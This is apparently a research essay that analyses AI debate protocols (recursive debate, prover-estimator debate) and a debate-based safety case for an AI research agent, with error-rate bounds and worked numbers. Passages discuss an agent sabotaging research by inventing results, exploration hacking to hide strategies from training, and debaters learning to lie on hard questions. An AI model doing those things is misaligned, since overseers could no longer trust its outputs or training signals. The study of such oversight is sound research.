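Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, reach a similar limit without a second debater. They call a computation robust if its result stays the same when up to a small fraction $\beta$ (their $\varepsilon$) of the human answers it uses are wrong. In one of their protocols, the AI system records every question and answer and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the record so that it can't change the record later. It then proves that the recorded answers lead to its result. The verifier opens $2/\beta$ entries at random and has a person check them. If more than a fraction $\beta$ of the answers are wrong, the chance that the verifier sees no error is at most $e^{-2}$, about 14%.

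If a computation can withstand 1% wrong answers, the person checks 200 entries, whether the record contains a thousand or a billion. Unlike recursive debate, this method requires the AI system to carry out the entire computation and the verifier to have an exact description of it beforehand. Li and colleagues show that this kind of robustness is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity in which the checker gives every answer the same weight. In the medical example, equal weights would mean checking the data only 25% of the time.

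Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every human answer being correct wouldn't mean much. They suggest creating it through redundancy, for instance by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. But their check tolerates less error than the computation does, because the verifier rejects the record if even one of the 200 entries is wrong. An honest system that errs in 0.1% of its answers, a tenth of the error rate the computation can tolerate, would fail the check 18% of the time.

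A small change that is not in the paper would fix this. If the person checks 2,000 entries and the verifier rejects only when more than ten are wrong, an honest system with an error rate of 0.2% fails about 0.3% of the time. A record with more than 1% wrong answers passes about 1% of the time. This works because the verifier can estimate the share of errors in one record, which it can't do from a single recursive debate because that ends with a single leaf.

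### What a harmless mistake costs

The completeness theorem of Li and colleagues does not guarantee anything for a defender that gets a few nodes wrong, even though it covers the arguments that can withstand errors.

Suppose 65 of 99 papers support a claim, and an honest defender mistakenly counts a 66th. Its conclusion is still right by a wide margin. But the challenger picks the miscounted paper with probability 1/66, and the defender then has to show that the paper supports the claim when it doesn't. If it answers the next sub-claims correctly, the rule contradicts its earlier answer and it loses immediately. The defender therefore loses 1.5% of its debates because of one first-level mistake that didn't change the conclusion. A dishonest defender with a false conclusion would lose 1.7% if it claimed 66 supporters at each of three levels and gave the fewest possible false answers.

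The rest of this analysis extends the theorems to defenders that slip, and is not in the paper. It makes three assumptions:

- Each answer has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being a slip.
- The slips are independent of which sub-claim the challenger picks.
- As long as the defender is defending a true claim, its splits pass both checks.

The defender can then lose only if the challenger picks a slip at one of the $d$ levels. The probability of this is at most $d\varepsilon$. A defender of a false answer loses with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. These two bounds guarantee that honesty does better only if

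$$d\,\varepsilon < \rho^{-d}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \varepsilon < \frac{1}{d\,\rho^{d}}.$$

| Depth | Highest safe slip rate, $\rho = 2$ | Highest safe slip rate, $\rho = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 4.2% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 0.01% | about 1 in 10 million |

At depth 10, an honest defender that gets 1% of its answers wrong could lose almost 10% of its debates, while a liar that places its false answers as well as possible would lose about one in a million. The liar has an advantage even after the challenger picks a false sub-claim, because it can keep giving false answers and the challenger may pick a true one next. An honest defender in the same position answers truthfully and so contradicts itself.

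The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Most liars would be caught much more often than the minimum, because the facts determine how many false answers they must give. If only 20 of the 99 papers support the claim, a liar that says 66 do has given 46 false answers. The challenger picks one of them 70% of the time. If the same proportions hold at all three levels, the liar loses 34% of its debates, and an honest debater does better at any slip rate below about 11%. The strict limits in the table apply to close questions, where a false answer needs only a few false sub-claims at each level.

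Assuming that slips are independent of the challenger's pick can also be too pessimistic. Under a majority rule, the challenger picks only from papers that the defender has counted as supporting the claim. If 66 of 99 papers actually support it, and the defender misjudges 1% of all papers, only about 0.5% of the papers counted as supporting the claim don't support it.

The opposite mistake, overlooking a supporting paper, can lose the defender the debate at step 3 but not at step 4. With 66 supporters, the sensitivity is 3.9. If the defender overlooks one of them, the sensitivity rises to 65/16, which is just over 4, and the defender loses before the challenger picks anything. An honest defender can run this check before presenting its answers, but a failed check doesn't show which paper the defender misjudged. A limit of $\rho = 5$ would allow four such mistakes, since 62 supporters would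 be enough, but it would also lower the guaranteed catch rate at depth 3 from 1 in 64 to 1 in 125.

### Challengers that look for slips

An honest challenger picks a sub-claim at random, but a lying one will dispute any slip it recognizes. With 99 sub-claims at each of three levels, the defender shows 297 answers. At a slip rate of 0.5%, the defender loses 1.5% of debates against a challenger that picks at random and 77% against one that finds every visible slip. The slip rate would have to be below about 1 in 19,000 to guarantee that honesty does better.

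The dual weights depend only on the rule and the defender's answers, which everyone can see, so a simple defence is to have a trusted program compute them and randomly draw the sub-claim to challenge. A lying challenger could then no longer target an honest defender's mistakes, and the guaranteed catch rate would stay the same. But an honest challenger could no longer use what it knows. When it can choose the sub-claim and tell which one is false, it catches a liar far more often than the guaranteed minimum. A random draw therefore suits questions on which the challenger can do little better than guess, as with obfuscated arguments.

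### Repeated debates and concessions

Repetition creates another difficulty if a single loss counts as a refutation. At depth 3 with $\rho = 4$, it takes 191 debates to be 95% sure of catching a false answer. A defender with a slip rate of 0.1%, well within the 0.5% limit, loses about 0.3% of single debates. But if it makes fresh slips in each debate, it has a 44% chance of losing at least one of the 191. If it makes the same mistake every time, like the defender that miscounted one paper, the chance is 95%. Counting losses instead of acting on the first would help in some cases, but it would hardly distinguish the defender that miscounted one paper from the careful liar, because they lose at almost the same rate.

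A better remedy might be to let the defender concede a mistake that doesn't matter. Once per debate, when the challenger picks a sub-claim, the defender could reverse its answer to that sub-claim, as long as the rule still returns the same conclusion and the split still passes the sensitivity check. The challenger would then pick again from the same split. The defender that miscounted one paper would concede the mistake, point to the other 65 and continue the debate.

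If an honest defender recognizes a slip once the challenger has picked it, the defender can concede it and now loses only when the challenger picks two slips in at most $d+1$ draws. If slips are independent, this happens with probability at most $\tfrac12 d(d+1)\varepsilon^2$. A liar can use the concession too, but its claim is still false afterwards, so the challenger's next draw is again a false sub-claim with probability at least $1/\rho$. The concession therefore gives the liar at most the equivalent of one extra level, and the liar still loses with probability at least $\rho^{-(d+1)}$.

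With $\rho$ at 4, allowing one concession raises the highest safe slip rate from 0.5% to about 2.6% at depth 3, and from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 15,000 at depth 10. The concession also makes repeating the debate much safer. At depth 3, being 95% sure of catching a liar now takes 766 debates, four times as many as before, but a defender that makes fresh slips in 0.1% of its answers has less than a 0.5% chance of losing any of them, compared with 44% without the concession. The argument must still pass the sensitivity check with one fewer supporter, so a defender with exactly 66 of 99 papers would still need a limit slightly above 4.

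## The error rate that prover-estimator debate allows

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025 and corrected in July 2026, the challenger only has to estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be true. The defender then says whether the challenger's estimates are too high or too low and chooses where the debate continues. A challenger that does not know where the flaw is can say so without losing. But the proof that debaters do better by being honest assumes that the defender almost never makes a mistake.

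A debate of depth $d$ with stability limit $\rho$ runs as follows:

1. The defender answers the question, and the challenger states the probability that the right answer is "yes". A trusted random draw turns this probability into a "yes" or "no". The defender receives $\rho^{-(d+1)}$ if the draw matches its answer.
2. The defender says whether the challenger's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the claim into $q$ sub-claims.
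3. The challenger gives a joint probability distribution for the answers to the sub-claims, which also covers how they depend on one another.
4. A second trusted draw picks a set of answers from this distribution, and the aggregation rule turns them into an answer to the claim. The defender gains if this answer differs from the challenger's earlier probability in the direction it predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
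5. The defender picks one sub-claim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that sub-claim and the challenger's probability for it.
6. When no levels are left, the defender makes a last call of "too low", "too high" or "about right", and a human judge supplies the answer.

With $k$ levels left, the defender's reward is

$$r_k = \rho^{-k}\, a_k\,(m_k - p_k).$$

Here $p_k$ is the challenger's probability for the current claim, and $m_k$ is 1 if the answer comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. The defender's call $a_k$ is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The stakes grow by a factor of $\rho$ with each level down and reach 1 when the judge decides. The challenger loses whatever the defender gains.

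### One debate with numbers

Suppose the claim is that most of five studies find that a drug works, and four of them do. Two of those four would have to be wrong to change the majority, so $\rho = 2$. With a depth of 1, the stakes are 1/4 for the opening answer, 1/2 for the split and 1 for the judge's decision.

The honest defender answers "yes". An honest challenger agrees with 100% and gives the right answer for each study, so the defender receives only 0.25.

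Now suppose the challenger lies and states 40%. The opening draw earns the defender 0.10 on average. The defender says "too low" and lists the five studies. If the challenger then goes back to telling the truth, the majority is "yes" every time. That is 60 percentage points above the 40% it stated, so the defender earns half of 0.60, or 0.30.

The challenger can also stay consistent with its earlier answer by claiming a 60% chance that two of the four supporting studies are wrong, with every pair equally likely. The majority is then "yes" 40% of the time, and the defender earns nothing from the split on average. But the challenger has now given each of these four studies a 70% probability of supporting the drug. The defender picks one and says "too low", the judge finds that the study does support the drug, and the defender earns 0.30.

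The defender gets 0.40 in both cases, so the challenger loses 0.15 by lying. The challenger halved the error in each study by spreading it over several, but the stake doubled. In general, stability ensures that moving an error down one level shrinks it by at most a factor of $\rho$, and the growing stakes offset that factor exactly.

### Why a challenger that can't find the flaw can avoid losing

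Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the challenger's defence with a false claim that has $q$ sub-claims. Exactly one sub-claim is false, and neither debater can do better than guess which. The challenger gives each sub-claim a probability of $1/q$ of being false. If there are five sub-claims under the AND rule, the challenger says that each is 80% likely to be true and that exactly one is false. The rule then always returns "false", which matches the challenger's probability of zero that the whole claim is true.

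The defender must now bet against one of these figures. If it bets that a sub-claim's figure is too low, it gains 0.2 when the sub-claim is true, which is four times in five, and loses 0.8 otherwise, so its average gain is zero. Betting that the figure is too high does no better.

The debate about 221 would work the same way if nobody could factor it. Instead of guessing an interval at each of the four levels, the challenger could estimate the probability that an interval contains no factor. It would say 50% for each of the first two intervals, 75% one level down, then 87.5%, and 93.75% for the last number. The defender would know no more than the challenger, so it would have no profitable call at any level.

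The soundness theorem covers every strategy $A$ the defender might use. For each one, there is a challenger that holds the defender's average payoff over all questions to at most

$$\frac{P[A \text{ answers correctly}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a small allowance for the challenger's imprecision. The proof builds the challenger by a series of corrections. It starts with equal probabilities for every possible set of answers. If some test based on the defender's own behaviour can tell these probabilities from the truth, it shifts them to defeat that test, and it continues until no such test remains. The number of corrections doesn't depend on how hard the questions are.

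Nobody could carry out this procedure, because each correction uses the true answers. The proof shows only that a suitable challenger exists, and training has to find it. The challenger's size grows with $2^{3q}/\eta^2$, which is manageable for five sub-claims but far too large for 99 papers. The theorem also assumes that the challenger can use whatever the defender knows. When a commenter on the 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving asked about a flaw that only the defender can locate, Irving replied that the debaters should be the same model or similar ones. He wrote that the result would not hold against a much stronger defender.

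A challenger in this protocol can therefore be very unsure without harm. Its errors matter only if the defender can predict their direction.

### What the defender must get right

The completeness theorem assumes that the defender has a single strategy which, on all but a fraction $\gamma$ of questions, meets three conditions at once:

- It answers the question correctly.
- It answers every sub-claim in the decomposition correctly.
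- It supplies the right evidence at every leaf.

The splits must also be $\rho$-stable on all but a fraction $\gamma$ of questions. The defender can then expect a payoff of at least $\rho^{-(d+1)}$ against any challenger, however powerful, on at least a fraction $1-2\gamma$ of questions.

The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a question if any answer in its tree is wrong, even if the debate never reaches that answer or the error wouldn't change the conclusion. If each answer had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the guarantee would cover practically no questions with trees of width 2 and depth 10.

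### The equilibrium theorem

The second main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues concerns the outcome that training should lead to, a Stackelberg equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, one player commits to the strategy that does best for it given that the other player will choose its best response. Here the defender commits first, because the proof can build a challenger only when the defender's strategy is known. The equilibrium is approximate, with slack $\alpha$, if neither debater can gain more than $\alpha$ by changing its strategy.

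The theorem says that the defender answers fewer than $5\varepsilon$ of the questions wrongly in every such equilibrium if these three quantities are small enough:

- The honest strategy may fail on at most a fraction $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of questions, and its splits may be unstable on at most the same fraction.
- The slack $\alpha$ must be below $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$.
- The challenger's imprecision $\eta$ must be no larger than $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$.

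The table sets $\varepsilon$ at 1%, so that fewer than 5% of the answers are wrong.

| $\rho$ | Depth | Reward for the truth | Highest failure rate and slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1/16 | 6 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 3 | 1/256 | 4 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 1/2,048 | 5 in a million |
| 4 | 10 | about 1 in 4 million | 2 in a billion |

Getting fewer than 1% of the answers wrong would take limits five times as strict.

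The proof compares what the defender earns with what it could earn by honesty. Let $w$ be the share of questions it answers wrongly. By the soundness theorem and the definition of the equilibrium, its average payoff is at most

$$\frac{1-w}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta + \alpha.$$

By the completeness theorem, the honest strategy would earn at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}} - \frac{2\varepsilon}{\rho^{d+1}}.$$

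Honesty can't earn more than $\alpha$ above the defender's actual payoff, or the defender would switch. Putting the two bounds together gives

$$w \le 2\varepsilon + \rho^{d+1}(\eta + 2\alpha) < 5\varepsilon.$$

The strict limit on failures comes from the subtracted term $2\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$. The defender gains only $\rho^{-(d+1)}$ per question by being honest, but can lose about 1, the stake in the last round, when a debate goes wrong. With $\rho = 4$ and depth 3, one such failure can wipe out the gains from about 256 honest debates, so failures must be much rarer than one question in 256 for honesty to remain worthwhile.

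The limit is far stricter when expressed per answer. With width 2, depth 10 and independent slips, a failure rate of 5 in a million questions allows about one slip in 420 million answers. A defender in ordinary recursive debate could make one slip in 19,000 answers and still win 90% of its debates against a liar that foresaw every slip. Neither per-answer rate is from the paper. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the theorem covers obfuscated arguments and ordinary recursive debate has no way to handle them.

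The limit on the slack may be just as hard to meet. If payoffs typically varied by about 1 from debate to debate, measuring their average to within 4 in 100,000 would take about 655 million debates. A training process could easily settle on strategies that look stable but are further than that from equilibrium. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports that the protocol's incentives don't reliably lead trained agents to its equilibrium.

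Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the average payoff shows whether training has succeeded, so a defender that makes too many mistakes should be noticeable. With $\rho = 4$ and depth 3, an average of 0.0035 would mean that at least 88% of the answers are right, provided that the challenger is close to its best response and $\eta$ is within the limit. A low average could come from lies or honest mistakes, and in either case the user would know not to rely on the answers.

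### Whether the limit has to be so strict

The proof shows that the limit is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. It assumes that the defender takes the maximum loss on every failed question, whereas most mistakes would go unnoticed or do little damage.

However, one slip really can cost that much. Return to the five studies, and suppose that the defender wrongly believes that the first study doesn't support the drug. It still counts three that do, so its conclusion is right. The liar, now the challenger, knows about the mistake. The debate, which is a constructed case and not from the paper, goes as follows:

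1. The liar gives the claim a probability of 100%, and the defender receives 0.25.
2. The defender says "too low". This sounds odd, but the honest strategy in the completeness proof always says "too low" about true claims and "too high" about false ones.
3. The liar claims that exactly two of the four supporting studies are wrong. It gives the first study a probability of 60% and the other three about 47% each. The majority now always comes out as "no", which costs the defender 0.50.
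4. The honest strategy continues with the study on which the challenger seems furthest from the truth. To this defender, that is the first study, which it thinks should have a probability of zero.
5. The defender says "too high". The judge finds that the study supports the drug, and the defender loses another 0.40.

The defender finishes with −0.65 instead of 0.25. In a deeper debate, the liar could lead it to the same position with a tiny error on one sub-claim per level, because the honest strategy follows the largest error it sees. At depth 10, the opening reward is only 1/2,048, so the defender would lose about 0.90 on such a question. One such question in about 1,800 would cancel its reward from all the others. Against a liar that knows the defender's mistakes, this strategy can't tolerate failure rates much above $\rho^{-(d+1)}$, though a more careful honest strategy might.

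The small reward for the truth is harder to avoid. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, Li and colleagues' bound on checkers that use $m$ human answers implies that a true claim and a well-disguised false one can differ in average payoff by at most $2m\rho^{-d}$. For $\rho = 4$, depth 3 and a single human answer, that is about 3%. Prover-estimator debate achieves 0.4%, so a better protocol could increase the reward at most eightfold, unless it used more human answers or the challenger could recognize false sub-claims by itself. The bound doesn't limit how much a protocol could reduce the loss from a failure.

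Li and colleagues also note that prover-estimator debate guarantees correctness only on average over questions, and only if the challenger adapts to the particular defender. Their own protocol avoids both limitations, but the error it tolerates from an honest defender also shrinks roughly as $\rho^{-d}$ on close questions.

### Calling a probability about right

The honest strategy in the proof never uses the option of calling a probability about right, so the theorems don't depend on it. The option could still help a defender that has doubts, because neither player gains or loses reward in a round where the defender uses it.

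A defender that says "about right" in every round can't lose anything. It receives either the opening reward or nothing. Suppose that a defender recognizes every question on which it might fail and says "about right" throughout those debates. A failed question then costs it at most the $\rho^{-(d+1)}$ it would have earned. If the failure rate is $\gamma$ and the other two limits stay as they were, the last step of the equilibrium proof becomes

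$$w < 2\gamma + 3\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the defender could fail on 1% of questions at any depth and still give fewer than 5% wrong answers. For $\rho = 4$ and depth 3, that is 256 times the failure rate the theorem allows. This extension is not in the paper. Its drawback is that a challenger that expects the defender to back off can deny a true answer without penalty, so the defender may earn nothing on these questions.

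The defender loses more when its doubts come late. If it first says "about right" with $k$ levels left, it may already have lost up to $\rho^{-(k+1)}$ in the round before. In the example, the defender would finish with −0.25 if it became unsure about the first study only when the judge was about to decide that study. This is better than −0.65 but still a loss.

When the defender doubts one sub-claim and is sure of the others, it can do better than back off, because it chooses where the debate continues. In the example, it could ignore the first study and continue with one of the three it is sure about. The liar could then declare the first study wrong without penalty and would need to cast doubt on only one of the other three, but the defender would still finish with at least 1/12, whatever the liar did. For the full guarantee to hold at greater depth, the argument would have to remain $\rho$-stable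 without the doubtful sub-claims, so the debaters should set $\rho$ somewhat higher than the argument strictly needs.

To use either option, the defender has to detect when its answer is uncertain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a challenger based on a language model could estimate its uncertainty by sampling several answers, and a defender could do the same. But sampling doesn't reveal errors that the defender makes every time, so the strict limit still applies to those errors.

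### The correction and the dispute over obfuscation

In the first version of the protocol, the challenger could give each probability as if it already knew the answers to the preceding sub-claims. These conditional probabilities caused the error in the main theorem. In the corrected version, the challenger gives a joint distribution, and only the unconditional probability of the chosen sub-claim carries over to the next round. The corrected version also ties the growth of the stakes to $\rho$, whereas the 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving left that growth as an adjustable number greater than 2.

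The correction also changes which arguments are admissible. Barnes's objection that stability rules out every argument in which errors accumulate applied to the original definition. Under the new one, the protocol accepts a proof that needs all of its $q$ steps if $\rho$ is set to $q$, but the defender's reward then falls to $q^{-(d+1)}$. For example, a defender could argue that a prime the size of RSA-2048 has no factors by repeatedly halving the range. This would take about a thousand levels, and the defender's reward for being correct would be about $2^{-1001}$, too small for any training process to detect.

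Barnes made a broader objection under the same post. She admired the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions recursively. She called the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, "a bit misleading" and expected it to be changed, but the corrected version still has it. Irving replied, "I agree with this!" He hoped for more experiments with human debaters and for datasets designed to provoke obfuscation, because most experiments since the original debates had been too underpowered to detect it.

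Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch based on debate, asked Barnes to explain. He suggested that she might have known all along that obfuscation threatens only completeness, but that the result should still be significant news to most people who worry about obfuscation. Or she might think that proving a small enough challenger exists is too weak a result to matter in practice. Barnes answered that she had always regarded obfuscation as a completeness problem. A judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but it is hard to do this without also rejecting honest arguments that are large and fragile. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples in her original post.

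The figures for the honest defender support Barnes. The protocol prevents a liar from gaining from an obfuscated argument, but it gives an honest defender of a deep or fragile argument so small a reward that a few slips can cancel it. Barnes sees two ways forward. Obfuscation may turn out to be rare in practice, perhaps because short, stable arguments support most of what the debaters know. Or someone may find a protocol that detects whether the debaters would know where an argument's flaw was if it had one. They would know this for a proof that the primality test works, because they understand the mathematics well enough to check any lemma quickly, but they wouldn't know which interval contained a factor if one did.

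## Whether winning more often is enough

Honest debaters will sometimes slip and lose under any protocol. This is a problem when people hold a debate to settle one particular question, because the honest side has to win that debate. In training, it is enough for truthful answers to earn more reward on average than false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues aim for this kind of training signal, and describe the reward as a random quantity only imperfectly correlated with correctness.

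The reward gap, written $\Delta$, is the difference in expected payoff between answering truthfully and answering falsely. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, $\Delta$ is the difference between the win rates of true and false answers.

The model in which both sides slip gives this gap directly. In that model, a defender with a true claim loses the true position at rate $D$ per level, and a challenger facing a false claim loses it at rate $C$. After $d$ levels, the defender's chances of winning are

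$$\frac{C}{C+D}+\frac{D}{C+D}(1-C-D)^d \quad\text{with a true answer,}$$

$$\frac{C}{C+D}-\frac{C}{C+D}(1-C-D)^d \quad\text{with a false one.}$$

Subtracting gives $\Delta=(1-C-D)^d$.

Suppose $D$ is 5%, $C$ is 1% and the depth is 20. An honest defender then wins only 41% of its debates, so the verdict on a true answer is usually wrong. But a defender of a false answer wins only 12%, so telling the truth is still the better strategy for winning. The slip rates here, and in the other unsourced calculations below, are invented for illustration.

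### How many debates it takes to see the gap

With $C$ and $D$ both at 1%, a true answer wins 57% of debates of depth 100 and a false answer wins 43%. One result is therefore weak evidence. If the defender's answer had a 50% chance of being true before the debate, a win raises that chance to 57%.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of many independent results is likely to stray from its expected value. Put the cut-off halfway between the two win rates, at 50%. The average of $N$ debates then falls on the wrong side with probability at most $e^{-N\Delta^2/2}$. To keep this below $\delta$, it is enough to run

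$$N=\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

debates. With a gap of 0.14 and a 1% chance of error, that is about 470. The inequality is cautious, and a normal approximation gives about 270. Either number is large for settling one question but small for a training run.

The gap shrinks by a constant factor with each level, and $N$ depends on the square of the gap. The table applies the formula to unrounded gaps, again with a 1% chance of error.

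| Depth | Gap if $C$ and $D$ are 1% | Debates needed | Gap if $C$ and $D$ are 5% | Debates needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82 points | 14 | 35 points | 76 |
| 20 | 67 points | 21 | 12 points | 624 |
| 50 | 36 points | 70 | 0.5 points | 350,000 |
| 100 | 13 points | 524 | 0.003 points | 13 billion |

The number of debates doubles about every 17 levels at a slip rate of 1%, and about every three levels at 5%. Repetition therefore works well for an argument with a million leaves, which needs only 20 levels, but not for a debate that is both deep and error-prone.

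Obfuscated arguments shrink the gap much faster. If the challenger can only pick one of $q$ sub-claims at random, the gap can be as small as $1/q^d$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that training would then have to run about $q^d$ debates before the challenger caught the flaw once. Their protocol needs on the order of $\rho^d$ debates to give a useful signal, which is far fewer if the argument is stable.

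These counts grow with $1/\Delta$, whereas Hoeffding's formula grows with $1/\Delta^2$. The smaller count is right if an honest defender never loses, because a single loss then proves that the answer was false. For example, a liar that loses one debate in 64 has a 99% chance of losing at least once in 292 debates. Now suppose that an honest defender loses 10% of its debates through slips and a liar loses about 11.6%, so that the gap is still one in 64. Telling them apart with a 1% chance of error then takes about 8,500 debates, roughly 30 times as many.

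### When every repeat contains the same mistake

All these counts assume that the debates are independent, which they aren't if a model misreads the same source every time. A majority vote over many repeats of a debate gives the right answer on questions where the honest side wins more than half the time, and the wrong answer on the rest. In each of the following cases, the honest side wins 57% of single debates.

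| Honest side's win rate on different questions | Right verdicts from a majority of many debates |
|---|---|
| 57% on every question | almost 100% |
| 100% on 57% of questions, 0% on the others | 57% |
| 90% on half of the questions, 24% on the other half | 50% |

In the last case, repetition makes the verdicts worse. Even small differences between questions limit how much repetition can help. When win rates across questions follow a bell curve centered on 57%, repetition can bring the share of wrong verdicts down to 1% only if the standard deviation is below about 3 percentage points.

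Using a different model for some of the repeats helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes, and when two language models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. Splitting the claim differently might help more, because the debate could then reach the judge without going through the sub-claim that the model always gets wrong.

Mistakes of this kind also affect what a debater learns in training. In the last case in the table, if a false answer wins whenever a true one would have lost, it wins 10% of the time on half of the questions and 76% on the other half. True answers still win more often on average, by 14 percentage points, but on the harder half false answers win more often, by 52 points. A debater that always told the truth would win 57% of its debates, whereas one that could tell the halves apart and lied only on the harder half would win 83%. For honesty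 to be the best strategy, true answers therefore have to win more often than false ones on every kind of question that the debater can recognize, not just on average.

Training has one advantage over simple repetition because it changes the debaters. If an honest debater keeps losing because of the same mistake, training puts pressure on it to do something else. It can learn to avoid the mistake if it sometimes tries the right move, but it can also learn to lie on those questions.

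### The safety case sketch

A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a system will do no serious harm where its developers plan to use it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection and produces something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The main worry is that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by inventing results.

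The sketch rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters to an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a somewhat higher limit, $\varepsilon$.
4. At that error rate, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

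The sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers, so mistakes and lies count equally towards the limit. It also doesn't require the correct side to win every debate, because the equilibrium is between policies, and a policy covers a debater's behaviour across all debates.

Since nobody can check a superhuman system's answers directly, the argument for a low error rate relies on a hypothetical process $M$, which would write out every possible argument and counterargument and show every path through the tree to simulated human judges. $M$ is far too large to run, but a debate should reach the same result by following a single path. The sketch repeats the 2018 comparison of a debate to a single game of Go. That comparison holds only if the debaters can foresee how each line of argument would end and choose the best one.

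The strength of this evidence depends on the slip rate and the depth of the debate. With $C$ and $D$ at 1%, a win favours the truth by about 10 to 1 at depth 10, but only by about 1.3 to 1 at depth 100. In the Elo system, which rates players of games such as chess and Go by their results, being right is worth about 400 points at depth 10 and about 50 at depth 100. At depth 100, a liar who is 50 points stronger than the honest debater would therefore win half of their debates. If both debaters are copies of one model, neither is stronger overall, but the model may still be 50 points better at arguing one side than the other.

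In the discussion under the version posted by UK AISI, a member of the team gave a reason to expect honesty to win. A single inconsistency can lose a debater a recursive debate, whereas in an ordinary debate the debater could hide it among many other claims. But this applies to an honest debater too, so the strength of the reason depends on how rarely the honest debater slips.

#### What the sketch assumes about skill

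To support the claim about equilibrium, the developers would have to show that some efficient pair of models can play the game nearly optimally, with the challenger needing at most a polynomial factor more computation than the defender. They would also have to show that training has stopped improving the debaters, and that it didn't stop at a local equilibrium, where small changes to a debater's policy no longer help but a very different policy would.

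The evidence for this is thin, as *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* concedes. Computers can quickly solve games of this type if all the strategies fit in a table, but a language model's strategies don't. The sketch treats exploration hacking as the main danger, in which a model avoids trying certain high-reward strategies so that training never reinforces them. For instance, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. The sketch therefore requires exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the models aren't passing up large rewards, and says nobody yet knows how to get robust ones. One idea is to train the challenger further while keeping the defender fixed, and see whether the defender's reward falls.

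A commenter on the post by UK AISI argued that a guarantee covering every case would be almost as hard to get as alignment itself, because it would have to make a model reveal any secret that people could verify, even a password that trial and error would never find. The same commenter thought that ordinary exploration problems could also be fatal, since the debaters have to play well over an exponentially large tree. This second objection matters more for honest mistakes, because a debater can fail to explore without hiding anything, for example by always misreading a source and never trying another reading.

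#### Using answers that are mostly right

The sketch treats each remaining error as if a system trying to cause harm had chosen it. The question is then whether the system could make enough errors in one run to do serious damage. Suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions, the error rate is 1%, and sabotage takes at least 30 bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in a run is below one in a million. If the system instead makes all its errors in one run out of every hundred, the chance is 1%, although the average error rate is the same. The assumption of deliberate harm is much too pessimistic for ordinary slips, because 30 unrelated mistakes would rarely add up to successful sabotage.

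The finished paper has to pass a stricter test. A version of the model trained as a checker debates it $n$ times, and the developers use the paper only if it is judged true every time. If a true paper wins 91% of debates and a false one 9%, ten debates would let almost no false papers through, but they would also reject 61% of the true ones. Random errors therefore make the method less useful but not less safe. But a flaw that the checker overlooks every time would pass all ten debates.

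### How close to optimal play is close enough

The step from nearly optimal play to mostly correct answers depends on the reward gap. Suppose a true answer would earn at least $\Delta$ more than a false one on every question, and the defender could gain at most $\alpha$ on average by changing its policy. If it answers a share $w$ of questions wrongly, it could gain at least $w\Delta$ by correcting those answers. Therefore

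$$w\le\frac{\alpha}{\Delta}.$$

The table shows what this permits if the defender is within 0.001 of its best possible payoff, or one win in a thousand.

| Debate | Reward gap | Highest share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 10, $C$ and $D$ at 1% | 0.82 | 0.1% |
| Depth 100, $C$ and $D$ at 1% | 0.13 | 0.8% |
| Prover-estimator, $\rho=4$, depth 3 | 1/256 | 26% |
| Prover-estimator, $\rho=2$, depth 10 | 1/2,048 | no limit |

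The same quality of play can thus guarantee nearly perfect honesty or guarantee nothing, depending on the size of the reward gap. This is why the prover-estimator theorem allows so little deviation from equilibrium. A safety case would have to state how far training is from equilibrium as a fraction of the reward gap, since even a small distance can be large relative to the gap.

Measuring this would be hard. By Hoeffding's formula, it takes about 9 million debates to tell whether one particular change of policy would gain 0.001, and someone has to think of the change first. The commenter on UK AISI's post also expected further training to keep raising the debaters' ratings indefinitely. If so, developers could never clearly tell from flattening returns that play was good enough, and would need another way to tell what level of play brings out what the model already knows.

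Honest slips weaken the bound further. Let $\gamma$ be the share of questions on which, because of slips the honest debater can't avoid, answering truthfully does not raise the defender's reward by at least $\Delta$. The answers to all these questions could be wrong, so the bound becomes $w\le\gamma+\alpha/\Delta$. This is much more lenient than the prover-estimator theorem, which in effect divides the failure rate, too, by the reward gap. The bound is more lenient because it assumes that the defender can switch to the truth on the questions where that raises its reward and leave its other answers unchanged.

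The gap also depends on the challenger. If the challenger never tries to refute anything, a false answer earns as much as a true one, so we can't tell from the defender's optimal play whether it is honest.

### Counting mistakes by regret

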